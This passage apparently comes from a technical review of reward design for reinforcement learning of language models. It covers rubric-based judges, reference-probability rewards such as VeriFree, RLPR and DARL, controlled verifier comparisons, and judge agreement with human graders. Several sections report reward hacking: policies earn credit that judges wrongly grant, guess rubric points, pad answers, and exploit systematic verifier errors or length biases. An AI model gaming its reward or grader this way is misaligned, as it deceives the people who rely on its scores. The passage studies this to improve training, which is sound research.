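They attribute the last reward's success partly to its bonus, which is meant to strengthen learning on questions with many criteria. But the bonus multiplies the reward of every response to a question by the same factor, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The ten-point lead over the weighted share must come from something else, such as the criterion weights, the handling of negative criteria or chance differences between training runs. The published significance tests account only for the choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs. GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses in both training and testing, so some of the gain may also come from the model adapting to that judge.

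One clinician reviewed 56 responses from the best policy and found 61% clinically acceptable. Acting on eight of them without further medical input could have caused serious or life-threatening harm.

### A wrong verdict and a wrong rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

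They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. To detect wrong verdicts, they had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same criteria. Every 25 steps, they calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. To detect wrong rubrics, they asked judges without the rubric to compare the trained policy's responses with the untrained policy's.

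| Measure (medical / science) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, early in training | 39% / 63% | 15–21% / 19–28% throughout |
| New credits that the panel rejected, late in training | 65% / 75% | no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 / −1.65 | −0.95 / −0.31 |

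With the weaker judge, most of the reward that the policy learned to get late in training was undeserved. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but they were the same kinds of errors. Both judges accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the response never stated, or gave credit for discussing a related topic. In the balloon example, such a judge might accept "Helium is lighter" as an explanation of the forces.

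The panel can also be wrong. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit it gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less often. Since Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both training and evaluation, part of their HealthBench gain may also be undeserved credit.

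Better verdicts also limited the loss of quality but did not prevent it (last row of the table). In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's responses as more complete (+1.07 points) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). The responses had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

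Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the criteria reward. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant sentence a policy might add. The evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't train with rebalanced rubrics. They also told the judges without a rubric to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response, which may have widened the gap. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

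The panel gave the untrained model 75% of the available weight when the model could see the medical rubric in its prompt, and 25% when it couldn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised the score without the rubric to at most 38%. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so training may have taught it mainly to guess which points a rubric would contain.

Other work studies how reliably answers are judged against each criterion in a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with fixed programs where possible and shows the judge only the context it needs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injects known biases into judges to study how policies exploit them. More accurate checking can't make up for a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

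### The probability of the reference answer

The second kind of reward needs neither a rubric nor a judge. In VeriFree, the method from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy π reads a question *x* and writes its reasoning *z*, but no answer. A program appends the reference answer *y*\*, and the reward is the probability that the policy would have written it:

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y^*|} p_i$$

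Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the reference answer's *i*th token, given everything before it. If the policy has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer after a given piece of reasoning, exact matching gives a reward of 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. VeriFree always gives 0.3, which is the same average reward without the randomness of sampling an answer.

The update makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Two earlier methods omit this weighting, so even when the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left and the correct answer is 6, they train the policy at full strength to write 6.

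VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MMLU-Pro from 33.3% to 46.9%, while training with a language model as verifier raised it to 47.0%. But VeriFree's reward is equivalent to exact matching, so it also penalizes correct paraphrases. Suppose one line of reasoning leads the policy to write the reference answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Another leads it to write the reference answer 20% of the time and a correct paraphrase 70% of the time. The second leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, yet it earns a reward of only 0.2, while the first earns 0.5.

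Long references cause a further problem, because the probabilities multiply. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of only 0.12, and a single unexpected synonym can bring it close to zero. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, therefore average the probabilities instead. They also subtract the average *r*′ that the reference gets without any reasoning, and limit the result to between 0 and 1:

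$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y^*|} p_i, \qquad \hat{r} = \text{clip}(r - r',\,0,\,1)$$

Every rollout for a question has the same *r*′, so the subtraction cancels when GRPO computes advantages. The advantages change only because rewards cannot fall below zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that made the reference answer less probable. Yu and colleagues also drop questions whose rewards barely differ between rollouts, which leaves fewer small differences for GRPO to magnify.

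Averaging the reference's token probabilities was essential. When the reward was instead their product, which is the likelihood of the whole reference, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, compared with 55.4% for RLPR and 41.4% before training. However, averaging penalizes errors less. Suppose the policy's reasoning ends with the false claim that helium is denser than air, and the probability of "less" in a 20-token reference falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The product becomes 19 times smaller, but the average falls by only 0.045. A synonym in the reference that the policy gave a low probability could lower the average just as much.

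### Agreement with human labels

Yu and colleagues tested how well these scores separate correct from incorrect responses. Human annotators labeled eight responses to each of 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

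| Verifier | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| general-verifier (Ma and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The RLPR paper reports that its score outperformed general-verifier by at least 20% on general questions and 2% on mathematics. The score outperformed general-verifier even when a model with just 0.5 billion parameters supplied the probabilities.

For a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1, the AUC equals (1 + *J*)/2, where *J* is Youden's index. The two scores on general questions therefore correspond to *J* values of 0.22 and 0.38. Binary verifiers produce many ties, which limit their AUC and give a continuous score an advantage in this comparison. The samples are small, and the annotators labeled responses from a fixed model, not from a policy trained on the reward.

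The differences were smaller in training. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% when trained with RLPR, 52.6% with a rule-based reward, 52.0% with general-verifier and 49.4% with VeriFree.

Neither probability reward depends on the answer the policy would write. VeriFree doesn't generate an answer during training. RLPR generates one and replaces it with the reference answer to compute the reward, but then reinforces the whole original response, including its answer. If the reasoning makes the correct answer, "Sweden", likely but the policy happens to write "Norway", then "Norway" gets the same advantage that "Sweden" would have.

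### Making room for other wordings

In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the remaining bias toward the reference's wording. They had a language model reword reference answers, and a manual check of 2,000 reworded answers found them all valid. During training, DARL policies assigned these reworded answers a higher probability than RLPR policies did.

DARL computes RLPR's average probability both for the reference, *r*(*y*\*), and for the policy's own answer, *r*(*y*). It then adds a small bonus if the policy's answer is slightly less probable than the reference:

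$$\bar{r} = (1-\beta)\,r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta r\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta r \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta r = \max\{r(y^*) - r(y),\,0\}$$

The factor **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The idea is that two answers probably mean the same thing if the policy assigns them nearly equal probabilities after the same reasoning, but this isn't always true. If the reference is "Sweden" and the policy assigns high probability to both "Sweden" and "Norway", then "Norway" could receive the bonus. A correct paraphrase receives no bonus if the policy assigns it a higher probability than the reference.

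With the default settings of β = 0.01 and γ = 10, the bonus is at most about 0.1% of the total reward. It can affect the advantages noticeably only when the rollouts' other rewards are almost equal. Yet Qwen2.5-7B trained with DARL averaged 46.5% on seven tests of logic, programming and writing, compared with 37.0% when trained with RLPR.

The paper's ablation suggests that the bonus explains only part of this lead. On three of the seven tests, RLPR averaged 52.8% and DARL 62.6%. With the bonus weight set to zero, which should make DARL equivalent to RLPR, DARL still averaged 59.2%, leaving 3.4 points for the bonus. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised the average across all seven tests by only 1.2 points.

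DARL scored 70.9% on the writing test and RLPR scored 67.5%, but both policies had trained only on reasoning questions. The result therefore shows how varied wording learned on those questions carries over to writing. It does not test how well the probability of one reference essay would work as a reward for writing a different essay.

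## Which design trains better models when they are compared in one experiment?

The experiments described so far used different policies, questions and amounts of training, so their scores cannot be used to rank the rewards. A fairer comparison is to train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward. The final grader must also differ from the training rewards, because a policy can adapt to the quirks of the grader used in its training.

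In such comparisons, the choice of reward makes little difference when answers are short and easy to check. It can decide the outcome when a correct answer can take many forms and recognizing it takes some mathematics. Rewards that compare meaning do not always train the best model. On long answers, BERTScore did about as well as ROUGE-L, and neither did well.

### Mathematics that is easy to check

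Fetanat's comparison of five mathematics rewards shows how far two runs can differ by chance alone. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 4,000 steps on GSM8K and part of MATH, with eight rollouts per question. A test problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts gives an accepted answer. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the share of 1,819 test problems solved.

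| Reward used in training | Gain, graded by exact match | Gain, graded by the 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (three runs) | 33.0, 29.3, 29.0 | 33.1, 29.4, 29.3 |
| Numeric tolerance | 29.1 | 29.7 |
| Symbolic comparison | 29.7 | 30.2 |
| 7B judge | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| 72B judge | 32.9 | 33.1 |

The three exact-match runs differ only in their random seed, yet their scores span almost the whole range in the table, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any of the five rewards. Even training with the 7B judge, which is the same model as the untrained policy, worked as well as training with a judge ten times its size.

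The five rewards could still differ in how well they train models. After training, every model solved at least 90% of the problems within 32 attempts, which leaves little room for one to score much higher than the others. Qwen's starting score was also oddly low, at 61% to 65% depending on the grader, whereas an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 95% under the 72B judge in a separate run. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting some simple fault in how Qwen answered, which any of the five rewards could do.

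Fetanat also trained models to write code, but those runs cannot be used to rank the rewards. Three of the five rewards relied on a test program with serious faults, such as storing the tests for one training dataset as text and never running them, so Fetanat discarded those runs. The other two rewards were judges. On more than 95% of the problems, they already accepted at least one of the untrained model's 32 answers, which left almost no improvement to measure.

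### Mathematics that is hard to check

Aggarwal and colleagues varied both the verifier and how hard the answers were to verify. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on either DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, or their Principia Collection, a set of synthetic problems with answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. On each dataset, they tried the rule-based Math-Verify, the small trained general-verifier and a prompted GPT-OSS-120B.

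The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks: PrincipiaBench, which requires the same kinds of complex answers; GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice; and the 2024 AIME. The last column averages all eight test sets. OpenAI's o3 graded the PrincipiaBench answers and was not used as a verifier in any of the runs.

| Training data | Verifier | PrincipiaBench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
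| None | None | 11.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 24.1% | 44.6% | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| DeepScaleR | general-verifier | 25.8% | 45.7% | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4% | 46.1% | 24.2% | 30.5% |
| Principia | Math-Verify | 14.9% | 32.3% | 5.5% | 16.3% |
| Principia | general-verifier | 8.3% | 31.1% | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Principia | GPT-OSS-120B | 29.7% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 31.8% |

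With DeepScaleR as the training data, models trained with the best and worst verifiers score less than two points apart on average, a gap that chance could produce. The gap is 22 points with the Principia Collection. With the two weaker verifiers, accuracy on the AIME fell well below its level before training.

Which dataset trained the better model also depended on the verifier. Training on the Principia problems produced a much worse model than training on DeepScaleR when Math-Verify graded the answers, but a slightly better one when GPT-OSS-120B did.

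General-verifier's failure is surprising because it seemed to be a fairly good grader. On 168 answers that Math-Verify and o3 had graded differently, it agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both accepted over 90% of the answers that matched the reference. But the published precision and recall imply that general-verifier accepted 14 of the 93 answers that did not match, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2.

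Even so, those rates give general-verifier a Youden's index of about 0.78, and random errors at that level should have slowed learning without reversing it. The collapse suggests that the errors were systematic and that the policy learned to trigger them. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. The DeepScaleR runs limit that conclusion, because the same verifier did no visible harm there.

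GPT-OSS-120B may have had an advantage besides its strength, because it supplied the reference answers in the Principia Collection. Each reference is the majority answer among eight of its attempts. But PrincipiaBench takes its problems and references from other sources, so the policy learned more than how to match GPT-OSS-120B's answers.

### Repairing software

For code, software tests can serve as the independent grader. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on Nvidia's open reasoning models, compared two ways of scoring a repair against the one that the project's developers wrote. One was lexical similarity, following SWE-RL. The other was a judge, Kimi-Dev-72B, which answered whether the two patches were similar in meaning. As in the work of Su and colleagues, the reward was the probability of a yes. For a generated patch *p* and the developers' patch *p*\*,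 the full reward was

$$r(p, p^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two patches are identical} \\ 0 & \text{if } p \text{ leaves the code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if a program cannot parse } p \\ s(p, p^*) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* is either the lexical similarity or the judge's probability. The researchers also tried setting every similarity below 0.5 to zero. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each version and had it attempt each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified four times. The model received the files that needed changing in one test and the four files that an automatic search ranked highest in the other.

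| Reward | Right files, average | Right files, any of four attempts | Searched files, average | Searched files, any of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Lexical, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Judge, zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

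Without the cutoff, the judge did better than lexical similarity in every column. It led by 0.4 and 1.1 points in the average columns, or about two to six bugs out of 500. With the cutoff, those leads shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points, and lexical similarity did better in one of the four columns. Making four attempts per bug reduces chance variation in testing, but not variation between training runs. The results slightly favor the judge, but it requires calling a 72-billion-parameter model for most patches.

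Wang and colleagues interpret the cutoff's effect as a sign that low lexical scores mislead training. This is plausible. If four patches had similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, GRPO would reinforce the best one, though all four are probably wrong. With the cutoff, all four rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The judge's low scores apparently carried some information, since removing them did not help. But the cutoff improved the average for lexical similarity by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the evidence is weak.

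Code repair suits lexical similarity because the existing code already determines the names and structure. Often only a few lines need to change, so many working patches will resemble the developers' own. The whole training stage also raised the starting model's average by at most 3.5 points, which left little room for a better reward to improve the results.

### Writing programs from scratch

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models write from left to right, and two are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes. The study trained all four with GRPO for up to 719 steps on the hard part of AceCode-87k, a set of programming problems.

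One reward measured similarity to a reference solution. Another, static checking, checked the program for errors without running it. A third ran software tests, and the remaining two checked only the format or the syntax. The table gives the simple average of each model's five published benchmark scores.

| Model | Before training | Similarity | Static checking | Software tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
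| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| DiffuCoder (diffusion) | 53.9% | 53.2% | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| Dream-Coder (diffusion) | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |

Training on similarity lowered the average for three of the four models. Its effect also varied widely between benchmarks. It raised DiffuCoder's score from 65.2% to 68.9% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, but lowered it from 13.4% to 7.1% on the more recent LiveCodeBench.

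Many of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since one HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points. Two of the five benchmarks repeat the problems of two others with extra tests, so the averages count those problems twice. All the benchmarks grade by running the program, which might favor the reward that also graded that way, but that reward came first for only one model.

The reference solutions are a likely cause of the weak results. A correct program can use a different algorithm and different names from the reference, while a program that copies the reference except for one comparison sign can fail every test. Ouyang and colleagues found that the two left-to-right models did learn from similarity to write shorter responses, because the references were concise, but matching that style doesn't necessarily make a program work.

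Similarity did better as a supplement. Adding it to the sum of the other four rewards raised the five-benchmark average from 71.1% to 72.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 50.0% to 50.7% for DiffuCoder. These gains are small, and Qwen2.5-Coder still did slightly better with software tests alone. For the two left-to-right models, training with software tests took roughly twice as long as training with format or syntax checks, while training with similarity took about as long as with those checks.

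### Explanations and other long answers

Explanations can't be checked by running tests, so people or a language model have to grade them. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with PrefBERT, a small encoder with 150 million parameters that they trained to predict quality ratings. They trained it on 19,000 pairs of a reference and a response, each rated from 1 to 5, and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

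An ordinary embedding reward encodes the two texts separately and then compares the vectors. PrefBERT reads both texts together, as an entailment model does, and turns the resulting vector *h* into a score:

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the encoder as well as the weights *w* and *b*, so the score can reflect whatever separated good responses from bad ones in the ratings, including differences that barely change an ordinary embedding.

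The policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, were trained with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts from three datasets: questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, general instructions, and instructions written to fit existing documents. Another run used a 3-billion-parameter preference model that does not use a reference answer. The table shows the share of responses rated at least 4 out of 5, first by GPT-4 and then by four of the paper's authors, who did not know which model wrote each response.

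| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B policy | GPT-4, 3B policy | People, 3B policy | Average words, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| Imitation of the references | 14.6% | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| Preference model | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

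PrefBERT was the only reward that produced a policy both GPT-4 and the human raters placed clearly above the untrained model. ROUGE-L and BERTScore made the smaller policy much worse, but the graders disagree about whether they harmed the larger one. Training with the preference model led the policy to write until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 favored these long answers, but people disliked them.

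The human results are less precise than they look. PrefBERT's overall figure of 51.0% cannot be the average of its published figures for the three datasets, which range from 55% to 60%. Its estimated win rate against the other models is also barely higher than ROUGE-L's, at 17.4% versus 17.1%. Formatting may explain part of PrefBERT's lead in the ratings. The policy trained with PrefBERT used structured formatting in 81% of its responses, up from 29% before training, and the raters often said such responses were easier to read.

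Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, because the rewards rose little during training. But GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a narrow range does not weaken the updates. The reference answers are a more likely problem. Imitating them lowered the share of good responses to about 14%, so the untrained policy already wrote better answers than the references. Li and colleagues note that many of these references, which come from Reddit, are casual and may be wrong.

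This would also explain why Chang and colleagues got good results from BLEU, which is no more sophisticated than ROUGE-L. In their experiment, imitating the references improved every model, so it helped to make outputs more like the references. Before choosing a similarity reward, a developer can check whether imitating the references improves the model. If imitation makes the model worse, rewarding similarity to the same references may too.

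The poor result for the preference model may depend on its size. In a separate experiment, Wang, Lee and colleagues compared preference models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Models trained with the smallest tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the largest. Training with the largest also gave the best chat results, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME was about three points higher than with the smallest. Li and colleagues lacked the computing budget for a large evaluator, so they did not compare PrefBERT with one.

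### Comparing short texts

Word overlap can beat embeddings when the texts are short. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, grade a response without a reference answer. A small language model predicts the instruction from the response alone, and the reward is the token F1 between the predicted and real instructions. If the question is which animal symbolizes the United States and the response is "pandas", the model may predict a question about China, which lowers the score because it shares fewer words with the real question.

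In this experiment, the researchers compared nine ways of measuring the match but trained no policy. They used 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. A score was correct on a prompt if it ranked the best of four responses first, so choosing at random would succeed 25% of the time. The table averages the results for four Qwen3 models that guessed the instructions.

| How the two instructions are compared | Accuracy |
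|---|---|
| Token F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| Harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L | 35.3% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Rating by Qwen3-32B | 31.8% |
| Embeddings from RoBERTa-Large | 27.7% |
| Rating by Qwen3-8B | 27.3% |
| Rating by the model that guessed | 21.0% |

Wang and colleagues point out that the meaning of a short instruction often depends on a name or number. F1 penalizes a guess that says "Los Angeles" instead of "New York City", two names that have similar embeddings but share no words. It also penalizes a guess that is on topic but broader than the real instruction, such as one that asks for an overview of the French Revolution instead of three causes of it.

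F1's lead over BERTScore is small, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four Qwen3 models. F1's lead over the single-vector embeddings is large. RoBERTa-Large was trained to fill in missing words, so an encoder trained to place paraphrases close together might do better. The scoring rule may also have put the language models' ratings at a disadvantage, because it counted every tie as a failure and a model that rates on a simple scale is likely to give several responses the same score.

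F1 can work here even though it scores paraphrases too low, because the test depends only on which response scores highest. A good response whose inferred instruction uses different words gets a low F1, but it still ranks first if the other three responses score lower. With a fixed passing threshold, the same low score would be a false negative.

A separate experiment used the method for reinforcement learning. The policy was a version of OLMo3-7B-Think that had not yet been trained on verifiable rewards, and the training prompts were 12,000 real requests to ChatGPT. In the comparison runs, the same small model rated each response directly, also without a reference.

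| Model that supplies the reward | Direct rating | Guessed instruction and token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.1% | 64.9% |

These are averages over five benchmarks, on which the policy scored 62.3% before training. Most of the smaller model's lead comes from its advantage of about three points on IFEval, an instruction-following test. The comparison suggests that a model too small to judge a response reliably can still supply a useful reward if its task is to write a short text that a simple formula can compare. Every run with guessed instructions used F1, so the comparison does not show that F1 was the best choice for training.

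## How well do these rewards agree with human graders, and where are judges biased?

Training a policy with every candidate reward is expensive, so researchers more often test a verifier on responses that people have already graded. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of responses on which the verifier and the person give the same verdict. But two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

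$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each grade 100 responses:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 85 responses, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.85. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the responses and both would reject 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.65. Kappa is therefore 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. A judge that accepted everything would be 75% accurate, but its kappa would be zero.

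When exactly half of the responses are correct, chance agreement is always 50%, so kappa equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which is also Youden's index *J*. Kappa applies to verdicts, so for soft scores researchers need another measure, such as the AUC that Yu and colleagues used for RLPR.

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two people on 1,000 responses and found a kappa of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.98. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4o disagreed with a person on about 3% of the responses. Kappa ranged from 0.91 on Skywork-OR1 and general science to 0.96 on DeepScaleR. A strong model of 2024 could therefore stand in for a human grader on these datasets when given a reference answer. The paper does not report how well the two people agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much higher GPT-4o's agreement could have been.

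### Two benchmarks named VerifyBench

Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench with questions from 41 sources in general, logical and mathematical reasoning. Twenty-two models wrote the responses, and at least two people checked each one. The benchmark has 500 responses for each of four answer types (numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text), half of them correct.

VerifyBench-Hard is a harder version of VerifyBench, built from 1.45 million responses that five language models graded. It draws on the responses on which the five judges split three to two, a sample of which people then graded. Of the 1,000 responses in the final set, 709 are wrong. The table shows the accuracy of several verifiers, including CompassVerifier, a 2025 family of models trained to compare responses with reference answers.

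| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, text answers only | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 51.6% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 90.8% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9% | 91.4% | 87.9% |
| xVerify, 3B | 90.4% | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier, 3B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 92.6% | 89.4% | 87.9% |

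On the hard set, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B barely beat a verifier that rejects everything. Much of Qwen3-32B's fall is explained by how Yan and colleagues chose the responses. They used responses that split five judges three to two, and Qwen3-32B was one of the judges. Either two or three judges must be right about each response, so their average accuracy in those votes has to be between 40% and 60%. When the researchers tested the five on the finished set, they averaged 61%. GPT-4o was not one of the judges, so its fall is better evidence that these responses are hard to grade.

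CompassVerifier lost far less accuracy than GPT-4o on the hard set, where its smallest version beat GPT-4o by 12 points. But 71% of the responses in that set are wrong, which favors strict verifiers and also explains why Math-Verify scored higher there than on the standard set. Accuracy alone cannot show how much of CompassVerifier's lead comes from strictness. The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score on the hard set, but its table lists many higher scores.

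Rewards that compare meaning are most useful for text answers. Yan and colleagues divide these into answers graded by looking for a particular word or expression and answers graded by comparing meanings. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.3% on the first kind and 85.3% on the second. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell less, from 93.6% to 90.4%.

Xuzhao Li, Xuchen Li and colleagues (2025) used the name VerifyBench for a separate benchmark of 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote one response to each question, averaging about 4,550 tokens, and experts graded the responses. The table shows results for verifiers that read the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which imply that the results cover 1,693 correct and 1,547 wrong responses.

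| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 8B | 90.1% | 85.5% | about 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.1% | 93.7% | about 12% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 79.0% | 93.0% | about 36% |

The first two have nearly the same accuracy but make different errors. In mathematics, xVerify accepted only 56% of the correct responses, while Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, accepted 80%. General-verifier accepted more than a third of the wrong responses. Ma and colleagues trained it to compare short extracted answers, so thousands of tokens of reasoning may have made its task harder. A verifier's error rates therefore apply to a particular kind of input as well as a particular model.

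### What accuracy predicts about training

Yan and colleagues also tested whether judges that score well on their benchmark are useful in training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using different judges to supply the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

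These figures describe only four judges. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (61%) and Qwen3-1.7B (81%) did harm, while Qwen3-4B (92%) and GPT-OSS-20B (95%) helped. The experiment included no judge between 81% and 92%, so it does not locate a threshold. The results also come from one small policy, and the paper shows them only as training curves.

An accuracy of 81% on VerifyBench corresponds to a *J* of 0.62. Random errors at that level would only slow learning, so the weaker judges probably made systematic errors or graded this policy's responses much less accurately than the benchmark's.

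In a second experiment, the model that wrote the solutions could not adapt to the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate those the judge accepted. On three mathematics benchmarks, the solutions accepted by GPT-OSS-20B produced a better model than those accepted by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a judge with 73% accuracy. A judge's accuracy thus matters even when no policy can exploit its errors.

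Among good verifiers, higher accuracy less reliably predicts a better trained policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier that was more accurate than the model they started from but produced a worse policy.

One reason is that the responses change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. They only hypothesize a similar decline in verifiers that have reference answers, because nobody has measured it directly during reinforcement learning.

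A fixed test set can also miss rare errors. Suppose a judge accepts any response containing a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one response out of 10,000. A test set of 2,000 responses has an 82% chance of not containing the phrase. A training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million rollouts, would produce the phrase about 530 times even if it never became more common, and each undeserved reward makes it more common. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training.

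### Lenient and strict judges

General-purpose models tend to accept answers they should reject. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge checking science rubrics had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives compared with a panel of stronger models. Yan and colleagues see the same tendency in VerifyBench-Hard, where most of the disputed responses were wrong. However, that share also depends on how many of the 1.45 million responses were wrong to begin with, and many of those responses came from small models.

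Some judges are instead too strict. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Xuzhao Li and colleagues found that verifiers trained for the task were generally stricter than general-purpose models.

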